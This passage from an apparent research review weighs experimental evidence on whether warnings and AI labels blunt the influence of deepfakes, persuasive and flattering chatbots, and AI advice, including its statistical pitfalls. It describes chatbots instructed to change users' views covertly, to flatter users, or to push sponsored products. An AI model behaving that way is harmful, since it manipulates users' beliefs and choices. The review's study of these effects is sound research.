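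The third experiment used an AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, apologises to her followers for eating a burger. When asked whether she had really been seen eating one, viewers who read the specific warning before this deepfake averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for viewers who saw the genuine recording without a warning. There was no control video, but if people who had seen no video would have answered 0, about half of the influence remained.

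The general warning did not make viewers detectably more likely to think that this particular video was fake (0.18 with the warning and 0.27 without, on the same type of scale), but it greatly reduced their belief in Carter's guilt. This is the reverse of the studies of AI articles and sycophantic chatbots, where warnings changed people's opinion of the source but had no detectable effect on their judgement. Perhaps the warning made viewers more reluctant to convict someone on the evidence of a video, even one they thought might be real. It seems to have had a similar but smaller effect on viewers of the genuine recording.

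Warnings should also be most effective for content like a confession. Carter's words count against him only if he said them, so a viewer who accepts that the video is fake has no evidence left from it. But a reader who learns that ChatGPT wrote an article in favour of trickle-down economics still has its arguments to consider.

### Believing the warning and the video

Some viewers may have been influenced because they did not believe the warning, which was just a line of text and could have been mistaken. Viewers who read the specific warning in the second experiment rated the chance that the video was a deepfake at 1.88 out of 3, which is close to "probably yes" but well short of certainty. Someone who thinks the video might be genuine is right to give it a little weight.

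Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned viewers who correctly identified the video as a deepfake. In the first experiment, these 52 people gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the average for all warned viewers. In the second, the 47 such viewers, who had read either warning, averaged 0.43, significantly above the control group. Across the three experiments, 129 viewers said they thought the video was fake, and about half of them judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

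This finding has several possible explanations. One is the continued influence effect, since most of what viewers knew about Carter came from the video and they had almost nothing to replace it with.

The fictional setup may also have confused participants. They knew or could guess that Carter did not exist, and then had to treat one video about him as fake within the story. People watching fiction usually judge a character by what they see him do, even though they know he is played by an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some viewers may have lost track of this "nested fiction", although none of the written explanations suggested that they had. The viewers who believed the video was fake were also not a random sample, and some may have meant only that it might be fake. Many of them pointed to visual flaws and never mentioned the warning.

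The researchers also excluded viewers who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, a detail from the last few seconds of the video. This would have excluded anyone who took the warning seriously and stopped paying attention, which would tend to make warnings look less effective than they are. The effect was probably small, because the warned and unwarned groups ended up similar in size.

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), supports the main result. In each of its two experiments, 1,250 people read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a local politician of being the driver. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was likely false. It clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt in both experiments,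 but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video. With about 250 people in each group, these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The second experiment also varied how credible the witness seemed. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The poor reputation reduced the video's influence, but the warning had a larger effect when she was introduced as a respected doctor. With both the warning and the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the influence of the doctor's accusation without a warning.

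In the study of AI articles, by contrast, the effects of the passage and the correction roughly added up. This may be because the passage discredited the source while the correction gave readers information about economics. The deepfake warning and the history of fraud were both reasons to distrust the same witness, and neither told viewers who was driving the car. Viewers who already distrusted her for one reason may therefore have had less trust left to lose for the other. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

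### Before against after

These experiments give little evidence about whether a warning works better before or after exposure. Only Williams-Ceci's team gave people similar information at both times, and neither version had a detectable effect, so the comparison does not show which timing works better. Spearing and colleagues placed a long passage about AI before the article, and a short notice or a correction after it. These treatments differed in length and content as well as timing, so any of the three could explain a difference in their effects.

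The only clear reductions from warnings, as opposed to corrections, came when people saw the warning before the content. This is consistent with older research on general warnings, but it could equally be a result of the materials, because both deepfake studies used only early warnings. A late warning about a deepfake is more realistic in one respect, because a platform can't flag a video until someone has identified it as fake, and many people may have watched it by then. Repeating the Carter experiment with the same warning placed after the video, but before viewers judge the person in it, would show whether they can still discount a confession they have already believed.

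Williams-Ceci suggests showing warnings at a different time, while people are writing, next to each biased suggestion. People could then question a phrase before building on it. This would also be closer to the permanent footnote in a chat window, except that the warning would appear only where there was something to question.

The delays were also short. Spearing and colleagues had participants do a one-minute puzzle before answering questions about the article, and in the other experiments people gave their judgements soon after the AI content. The older research found that the benefit of a warning can fade, so a warning that removes 60% of a video's influence in the first few minutes might remove much less a week later. None of the AI studies followed people long enough to find out.

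The tasks also leave out the situation that usual notices are meant for. People judged fictional officials or gave opinions on public policy, and in most cases the researchers chose the topic. They did not ask the AI a factual question of their own, look up its answer elsewhere, or make a decision that would affect them. The patient does all three if she follows the notice and checks the answer. An experiment that let people check could find a larger benefit than any of these experiments did.

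## Why do warnings weaken AI persuasion in some conversations and not in others?

Someone who talks to a chatbot can object to a claim or ask for evidence, which she can't do with an article or a video. This could make a warning more useful, because a suspicious user can test what the chatbot tells her, or less useful, because the chatbot can answer each of her doubts. In 2026, three teams reported large experiments on warnings in conversations. Two found that their warnings made the chatbot less persuasive, and one found no reliable effect.

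### Three warnings and their results

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reported the largest reduction of the three. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, people gave their views on a political topic before and after at least three exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some people read a short warning that language models make honest mistakes but can also "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", because someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

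In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined four ratings with a choice of which of two housing charities should receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the shift in this outcome by 1.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points (−0.04 to 6.5). A specific version, which added which side the chatbot would take, reduced it by 3.5 points (0.1 to 6.9).

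Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments and estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, or by 46% for the general warning alone. The effects of the general and specific warnings did not differ reliably (p = 0.86), but the intervals are wide enough that one could be much more effective than the other. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings that gave people a political reason to distrust a chatbot. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued against that belief over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some Democrats read that ChatGPT's training data had a "right-wing skew", while some Republicans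 read that it had a "liberal skew". A stronger version of the warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and by 0.86 after the heavier one, so the warnings reduced the chatbot's persuasion by 23% and 28%.

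Another group read an even-handed note that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a preprint of the same study, reports an estimated effect of 0.03 points for this note, with a standard error (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 0.09. That is about 2% of the shift in the unwarned group, with a plausible range from −12% to 17%. Of all the warnings in these conversations, this note is the closest to the standard notice that AI can make mistakes.

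Ibrahim and colleagues displayed two warnings about flattery ("even when you are wrong") in a banner above the chat. The warnings lowered trust but did not reliably change people's views of their own conflicts, though most of the results on those views were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. People who saw the warnings also thought the chatbot was less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

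### How large is the reduction in attitude change?

The paper by Orchinik and Rand also supports a much smaller figure than 48%. Without a warning, people's views moved 8.42 points towards the chatbot's side. The warnings reduced that shift by 2.06 points, or 24%.

The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then pooled the percentages, whereas the 24% compares two averages in points. For example, if a warning reduces the shift from 2 points to 0.5 on one topic and from 16 points to 12 on another, the reductions are 75% and 25%, which average 50%. But the average shift falls from 9 points to 6.25, a reduction of 31%.

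The pooled figures also weight some topics more than others, and the weights differ between percentages and points. The 24% is imprecise because the interval for the unwarned shift runs from 0.50 to 16.34 points.

Orchinik and Rand prefer to report the reduction as a percentage because the size of the shift varied so much between topics. This is reasonable, but it can exaggerate the benefit of warnings. If an unwarned group happens to shift a lot by chance, the percentage reduction is larger and also looks more precise, so it gets more weight in the average. The pooled percentage reduction is more than eight standard errors from zero, whereas the pooled reduction in points is only three. The separate results for the two experiments were between about two and three standard errors from zero, which suggests that the pooled percentage may be less certain than it looks.

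The shift in unwarned people's views may also overstate the chatbot's effect, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge. The chatbot argued against people's starting views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale, where its side was chosen at random. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nothing happens in between (regression to the mean). Here, that drift would look like persuasion. Comparing warned with unwarned people avoids the problem, because people were randomly assigned to read the warning and both groups would drift equally.

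If some of the 8.42 points would have occurred anyway, the warnings removed a larger share of the chatbot's real influence. For example, if 3 points would have occurred anyway, the chatbot's influence would be 5.42 points, and a reduction of 2.06 would be 38% of it. The figures from DiGiuseppe and Robison have a similar weakness, because their participants all initially held a mistaken belief. Neither team included people who had no persuasive conversation, so neither can properly calculate how much influence remained after a warning. "A quarter to a half" is a fairer summary of the two papers than "half".

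### How much disagreement is there to explain?

These experiments differ less from the one on flattery than they first appear to. People given the heavier political warning agreed with the mistaken belief 0.22 standard deviations more than unwarned people did (0.11 to 0.33), and those given the lighter one agreed 0.18 more (0.06 to 0.29). The warnings about flattery reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, with intervals reaching 0.19 and 0.20. These differences between the two studies could easily be due to chance. The studies differ more clearly on willingness to repair the conflict, where the estimate for the longer flattery warning was almost exactly zero.

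Comparing the percentage of influence each warning removed would be more useful, but Ibrahim and colleagues had no group that talked to a non-flattering chatbot, so their percentage is unknown. The conversations about economics moved unwarned people by 0.84 standard deviations. If flattery moved people by only 0.3, a reduction of 0.09 would be 30% of its influence, slightly more than the heavier political warning achieved.

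Earlier research did include a comparison without flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. So the banners probably had some influence to reduce. But that doesn't replace a comparison group in the same experiment, especially when a small change in the baseline could change the percentage a lot.

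The differences may therefore be partly statistical. They could also reflect the content of the warnings, the subject of the conversation, what people could say back or how the warnings appeared on the screen. The three studies differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which factor matters. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative.

### A motive to persuade, or just the possibility of error

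Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) varied the content of a notice while keeping the chatbot and the format the same in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both with an AI label. For a third group, the card and banner added that "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". This group's card also included the chatbot's side, its actual instructions, and a statement that these told it to hide its aim.

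Views moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the disclosure of intent. The label's effect was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. This makes sense because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The disclosure of intent gave people new information and roughly halved the shift.

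Regression to the mean is less likely to have distorted these figures than those of the American studies. The chatbot argued for its assigned policy whatever people thought at the start, and their average starting view was almost exactly 50, so extreme answers on the two sides should have shifted in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out.

The table shows the reductions in all four studies. Some of the intervals are approximate because they treat the unwarned shift as exactly known.

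| Warning or label | Mentions a motive? | Mentions a direction? | When people saw it | Reduction in the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can prompt AI to persuade | Yes | No | Before | 46% (33% to 58%) |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | No | Yes | Before | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | No | Yes | Before | 28% (16% to 40%) |
| AI may be biased | No | No | Before | 2% (−12% to 17%) |
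| AI label | No | No | Before and throughout | 0% (−20% to 19%) |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Yes | Yes | Before and throughout | About half (35% to 73%) |
| This chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | No | Yes | Throughout | Unknown |

Two comparisons in the table come from within a single experiment. Disclosing intent worked much better than an AI label, and warning people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party worked better than noting that AI may be biased. Both differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the content of a warning matters and that a general reminder about AI can fail even when people see it just before the conversation.

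A warning may not have to mention a motive. The lighter political warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other side and that the model might "inadvertently reflect" that side's views. It didn't mention any intent to persuade, yet it reduced persuasion by 23%. People don't seem to need to know the direction of the bias either, since the general warning from Orchinik and Rand didn't give one. The banner about flattery did give a direction, but apparently didn't help much.

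More broadly, the warnings that clearly worked may have done so because each gave people a reason to suspect that the chatbot's answers served someone else's purposes or the other political side. The banner about flattery instead described a chatbot too quick to take the user's side. This explanation fits all the rows in the table, but it comes from looking at the results, and no experiment has tested it.

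None of the studies compared "AI can make mistakes" directly with "someone can prompt AI to persuade you". Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned both honest mistakes and motives, so their experiment can't show which part helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out a similar limit to their disclosure of intent: they can't tell whether people reacted to the aim, the method or the instruction to conceal the aim. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide something might be alarming on its own.

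Telling people about an AI's motive doesn't always protect them from its influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose from a list of products, and the researchers had randomly selected one in five to be sponsored, so random choice would lead to a sponsored product 20% of the time. People using ordinary search results with sponsored placements chose one 22.4% of the time. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored products, more than half of the people chose one, even though they had learned in advance that it would promote certain products.

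The chatbot therefore kept much of its influence. Even if everyone would have chosen a sponsored product without the disclosure, more than a third of the effect remained. Shoppers might have less reason to resist than people discussing politics, because a sponsored product can suit them as well as any other.

### Claims about the world, or a view of oneself

People in the political conversations judged policies and economic claims, whereas people who talked to the flattering chatbot judged their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning could be less effective against flattery because flattery changes how users see themselves. They cite research on human flattery, in which people responded to compliments they recognised as insincere.

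One of their results fits this explanation. The warnings made people trust the chatbot less, but did not detectably change how understood, validated and cared for they felt. If people became more certain that they were right because of those feelings, trusting the chatbot less would make little difference. This resembles the argument that ease of recall can keep affecting judgement after people stop considering it good evidence. But the experiment did not establish that the feelings changed anyone's judgement, so the explanation is still a guess.

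People may also be less willing to correct for flattery. In the American political experiments, the chatbot mostly argued against what people already thought, so a warning gave them a reason to keep their opinions. To act on a warning about flattery, people have to give up a pleasant conclusion about themselves. Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias include wanting to correct it, and someone who has just heard that she was right to snub a friend may not want to.

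The British experiment offers a weak check on this idea, because its chatbot also talked to people who already supported the policy and tried to strengthen their support. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of disclosing intent depended on people's initial support. But the tests they describe seem to concern anger and counterarguing, not the final change in attitude, so they don't show whether people resist a persuader less when they already agree with it.

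According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels also failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. If so, warnings can fail against flattery outside personal conflicts too. But confidence in one's own opinions is partly a view of oneself, so this finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

Warnings can fail even when people are judging a claim about the world rather than themselves. The even-handed note had almost no effect on beliefs about economics, and the AI label had almost no effect on views about policy. The existing experiments can't show whether judgements about oneself are harder to protect. To find out, researchers would need to test the same kind of warning on both sorts of judgement, with a comparison group for each.

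Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that general warnings fail because people think the problem applies to others. The students in the phone book experiment similarly reported that an ID number would affect other people more than themselves. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced attitude change even though it was no more personal than the banner about flattery. Adding that the chatbot had instructions "to persuade you" made no detectable difference. A lack of personal relevance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the conflicting results, although it could matter more when the warning is about flattery.

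### A chance to argue back

In older research on forewarning, people who expected an argument seemed to prepare objections to it. Chatbot conversations leave a written record, which gives researchers a better chance to see whether warned people argue more.

DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare 2,010 of their conversations in pairs and judge which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the heavier political warning wrote more and argued more. They were not detectably more dismissive, although the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found something similar. Disclosing intent raised the counterarguing people reported afterwards by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, and people who saw the disclosure sent slightly more messages than the group with no notice.

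So the warnings apparently didn't work by making people ignore the chatbot. But it is hard to show that arguing back protected them. In the British study, people described their counterarguing after giving their final opinion, and remaining unconvinced might have led them to remember more objections. The American transcripts avoid this problem, because people argued before giving their final answer. Even there, a warning could have made people both more argumentative and less willing to change their minds, without one causing the other.

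A chance to argue doesn't explain the flattery result on its own, because people in that experiment had eight turns with the chatbot, compared with three rounds in the experiment on economic beliefs. But the flattering chatbot gave them little to argue against. To resist it, they would have had to argue the other person's side of the conflict themselves, while the chatbot kept telling them they had behaved reasonably. Warnings might work in political conversations by prompting people to defend their opinions, which wouldn't help when the chatbot is already defending those opinions.

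Spearing and colleagues' warnings about an AI article had no clear effect, perhaps partly because readers couldn't argue back. Spearing and colleagues suggested that the readers lacked knowledge. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the political warnings worked better for people who said they knew more about the topic. People may not need much knowledge to resist an argument, though they presumably need it to resist for good reasons.

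The chatbot in that study argued for the consensus among economists. Among people who had strongly agreed with a mistaken belief, 34.4% abandoned it when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavier warning. If the economists are right, the warning kept some people from correcting a mistake. Democrats read in the warning that the chatbot leaned right, while Republicans read that the same chatbot leaned left, and people in both parties changed their minds less.

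Arguing with a chatbot would help the patient asking about fatty food if the chatbot was repeating the summary's bad advice, but it could harm her if the chatbot was correctly telling her that the summary was wrong.

### A screen beforehand, or a banner throughout

Both American political studies showed their warnings on a screen before the conversation, whereas the flattery study showed a banner during it. The evidence doesn't support the simple explanation that people read screens and ignore banners.

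The even-handed note about bias also appeared on a screen before the conversation, but it had almost no effect. In the British study, the AI label appeared on a card and a banner. People had to stay on the card's page for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% later remembered the label correctly, yet it did not reduce persuasion. Showing people a notice beforehand is therefore not enough to weaken AI persuasion.

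People did notice the banner about flattery, because it changed their opinion of the chatbot. But some may have read it too late for it to help much, after the chatbot had begun to reassure them. A separate screen gives people time to decide how to treat the conversation before it starts. A banner competes with the conversation for their attention, even if it stays visible.

The successful disclosure in the British study used both a banner and a card, so it is unclear whether the card was necessary. People who saw only the banner would have learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, but not exactly what those instructions were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure.

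Researchers could separate the effect of a warning's format from that of its content by showing the same sentence either on a screen before the conversation or on a banner throughout it. They would need to test both formats with a chatbot that argues against people and one that flatters them, and include people who talk to a neutral chatbot. If "this chatbot has instructions to agree with you" failed in both formats while "this chatbot has instructions to change your opinion" worked in both, the banner would no longer plausibly explain the flattery result.

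## Do warnings help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The chatbots in the political experiments were told to change people's minds, so any loss of influence could count as protection. But most people who consult a chatbot just want an answer, and the answer is often right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, found that trust in chatbots made participants more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Similarly, warnings in the experiment on economic beliefs kept some people from accepting the experts' view.

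How much people should discount an answer depends on both how often the system errs and how often they would be right without it.

### How much weight an AI answer deserves

Suppose the patient has to decide whether people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat. On questions like this, she is right 60% of the time without help. She asks an AI system that is right 70% of the time, and it disagrees with her. Assume their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong when she is wrong than when she is right.

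Suppose a user gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI system gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of questions, and only she is right on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. They disagree on the combined 46%, and the system is right in 28/46, or about 61%, of those cases, so she should switch to its answer when they disagree. If the system is right only 55% of the time, the two figures become 22% and 27%. It is then right in 22/49, or about 45%, of disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

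On a two-way question, then, she should switch whenever the system is more accurate than she is, even if their errors are not independent. If the system tends to repeat myths that she believes, they will disagree less often, but the more accurate one will still be right in most of their disagreements. Their agreement should reassure her less, however, because both answers could come from the same myth.

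The same arithmetic shows how much influence a perfect warning would leave. Suppose she assumes at first that the system is right 90% of the time, and then learns the true rate. Before she asked, she gave the system's answer a 40% chance of being right. The last column shows how much of the rise from 40% to 86% should survive the news:

| How often the system is right | Chance that its answer is right when they disagree | Influence she should keep |
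|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 100% |
| 80% | 73% | 72% |
| 70% | 61% | 46% |
| 60% | 50% | 22% |
| 55% | 45% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |

A warning should undo the influence completely only if the system does no better than a coin toss. If 46% of the influence remained after the warning, that would be a failure for a fabricated confession, but exactly right for an adviser whose accuracy turns out to be 70%. Someone warned about that adviser should still switch to its answer, but with less confidence. An experiment that recorded only their choice would therefore show no effect, even though the warning had removed more than half of the influence on their confidence.

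The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true in every row of the table, so she can't use it to work out which row she is in. Even an accurate figure for the system's overall accuracy would only partly help, because a system may be right about nearly all capital cities but far fewer drug interactions. A system could instead give a confidence level with each answer. She would also need a realistic idea of her own accuracy, which she can't get from a notice about AI.

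### Accepting less or choosing better

A reader who doesn't know the error rate can still do well if wrong answers seem less convincing to her than right ones. Signal detection theory describes this ability with a model in which right answers seem more plausible to her on average, and she accepts any answer whose plausibility is above some threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average plausibility of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. Her response bias is how readily she accepts answers in general, which depends on where she sets the threshold.

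The formula for sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how well people can tell AI from humans in online conversations.

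Suppose that unwarned readers accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Their d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. With a warning, they accept 75% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so their d′ is 0.67 − (−0.13) = 0.80. They accept fewer wrong answers, but they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the warning had only raised their threshold for accepting an answer and left d′ unchanged, they would have accepted about 36% of the wrong answers instead of 45%.

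A simpler measure would not show this, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is 30 percentage points both times. Neither measure is always better. d′ assumes that plausibility follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, which may not be true.

Whether such a warning does more good than harm also depends on how many of the system's answers are right. If 90 out of 100 are right, unwarned readers accept 81 right answers and 6 wrong ones, while warned readers accept 67.5 and 4.5. The warning leads them to reject nine more right answers for each additional wrong one they reject. If only half of the answers were right, the ratio would be one to one. A warning with a nine-to-one ratio could still be worthwhile for the patient if bad advice about her diet is much more harmful than missing good advice, but it would not be for someone looking up how long to boil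 an egg.

Researchers in this field rarely report sensitivity. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in the main table of their review and mention signal detection for only one, in which Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin varied how polite a chatbot was. But some experiments on warnings report enough data to calculate sensitivity.

### A disclaimer on logic puzzles and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer alongside two other ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Their 400 American participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test, each with five options, and estimated the number of beans in photographs of two jars, which held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans.

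Participants answered each question on their own, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers selected good and bad advice about equally often, whatever GPT-4o's real error rate. Each participant saw one of four versions:

- plain advice, with a recommended answer and a short explanation
- the same advice with a disclaimer at the end, which began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the system might not know the person's full context
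- advice with uncertain words in pink or red, where the model had given a word a probability below about 61% or 37%
- an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Over-reliance is the share of people who followed advice that was no better than their own answer, and under-reliance is the share who rejected advice that was better. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it. The values of d′ are calculated from the paper's figures.

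| | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: under-reliance | Logic: d′ | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance | Jars: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | 61% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | 53% | 26% | 0.57 |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 58% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 45% | 55% | 0.00 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less often and, if anything, good advice more often. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04) and was the only one of the three interventions to produce a significant improvement.

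This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper makes twelve comparisons of this ratio without adjusting for their number, so one result like this could easily be a fluke. The tests also seem to be one-sided, since the paper gives p = 0.5 for two identical figures. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value of 0.04. The disclaimer also had no detectable effect on how many logic questions people got right. Across all four versions, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, accuracy would have reached 62%.

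With the jars, the disclaimer only made people more cautious. Over-reliance fell by 8 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6, so d′ barely changed. The result is similar under a stricter definition, which counts people as relying only if they adopted nearly the exact number. Over-reliance fell significantly, from 32% to 21%, but under-reliance rose from 53% to 61%.

Highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced over-reliance on the logic questions, but people who saw them also seemed to reject more good advice. The implicit answer worked worst with the jars, where people followed good and bad advice equally often. Bo and colleagues suggest that the final calculation was more effort than some participants thought the advice was worth. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the rise in under-reliance from 20% to 55%. This may be a misprint, because under a looser definition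 a smaller rise, from 9% to 33%, has a p-value below 0.001.)

The results may differ between the tasks because people can check an argument against the question in front of them, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. A general warning also helped Vicente and Matute's participants, who could check the AI against the tissue sample. But the results are so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance.

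The effects on confidence were also mixed. On the logic questions overall, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the advice than when they chose rightly. This pattern was significant on its own only with highlighting. Among people who followed the advice, confidence rose less after bad advice than after good advice only with the disclaimer. With the jars, confidence rose more after right decisions than after wrong ones only with the implicit answer. All three interventions made people rate the advice as less helpful, though the disclaimer took hardly any extra time.

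The experiment may also have been unusually favourable to a disclaimer because participants had already thought about each question before they saw the advice, which many chatbot users don't do. But it may have been unusually unfavourable too, because the researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so those who read the reminder to verify could only think again.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested the standard ChatGPT notice in a trial with medical students. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses.

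### What happens to right answers

The best evidence that a general warning can improve discernment comes from a larger set of questions. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, gave 419 people 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A third of the answers were right. The researchers had prompted the model to make another third subtly false and the rest obviously false. In one example, the right answer gave a colour as white, the subtly false one as pale violet, and the obviously false one as neon green. Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer, based on ChatGPT's notice of 2023. These are the average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5:

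| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer but had no detectable effect on those of right answers. The paper's test statistics imply that any drop for right answers was no more than about 0.08 points. The gap between the ratings of right and subtly false answers widened by about a quarter. Still, warned participants recognised only 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate, compared with 25% for unwarned participants, and they were no less likely to "like" or share false answers.

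Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, so the warning was more justified than it would be for most chatbots. Nahar and colleagues point out that greater motivation can't help people who lack the knowledge to spot an error, and that their participants may have been better than most at telling truth from falsehood. Many of them may have known a little about topics like the colour of things in space, but the patient knows less about pancreatic enzymes.

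An AI label had almost the opposite effect in a Chinese experiment. In *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the social media site Weibo. GPT-4 wrote four of the posts from accurate articles and four from rumours that an official Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. Each post randomly appeared with or without a red label saying that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

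The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false ones. The paper's coefficients seem to imply a rise of about 0.7 points, which is surprisingly large. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked true posts down further when they saw the label. On one of the two topics, the label also raised their ratings of false posts less.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and also with coldness, which makes the explanations in true posts seem worse. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in many Western countries. A simpler explanation may be that the label just made readers less sure of their first impression. The researchers had selected true posts that people found credible and false posts that people doubted, so less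 certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. Four false posts on two health topics are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

A British experiment found a drop similar to the one for true posts. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), 3,861 adults read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A line attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but did not detectably change their support for it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The experiment had no false article for comparison, so it can't show whether the label affected discernment.

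Only the warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues mentioned errors, which might explain why it helped people and the two labels didn't. But the studies also differ in country, subject and type of text, and none of them compared a label with a warning.

Psychologists had already found that warnings can damage belief in true information. In 2007, Gerald Echterhoff, Stephan Groll and William Hirst reported that a warning about errors in a written account could make eyewitnesses reject details that the account had got right. They called this the tainted truth effect. Late warnings have reduced false memories in eyewitness research, but part of that reduction may come from a general distrust of the account. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 research by Hameleers and by van der Meer and colleagues in which labelling one text as misinformation reduced trust even in unrelated information.

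Labels on some items can also make the others more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real news photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels reduced belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in the unlabelled ones by about a fifth as much. This increase helps with real photographs but does harm with fakes that nobody has caught. A permanent notice under every AI answer avoids the problem within one chatbot, but a notice under selected answers could make the rest look checked.

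### Advisers who are wrong half the time

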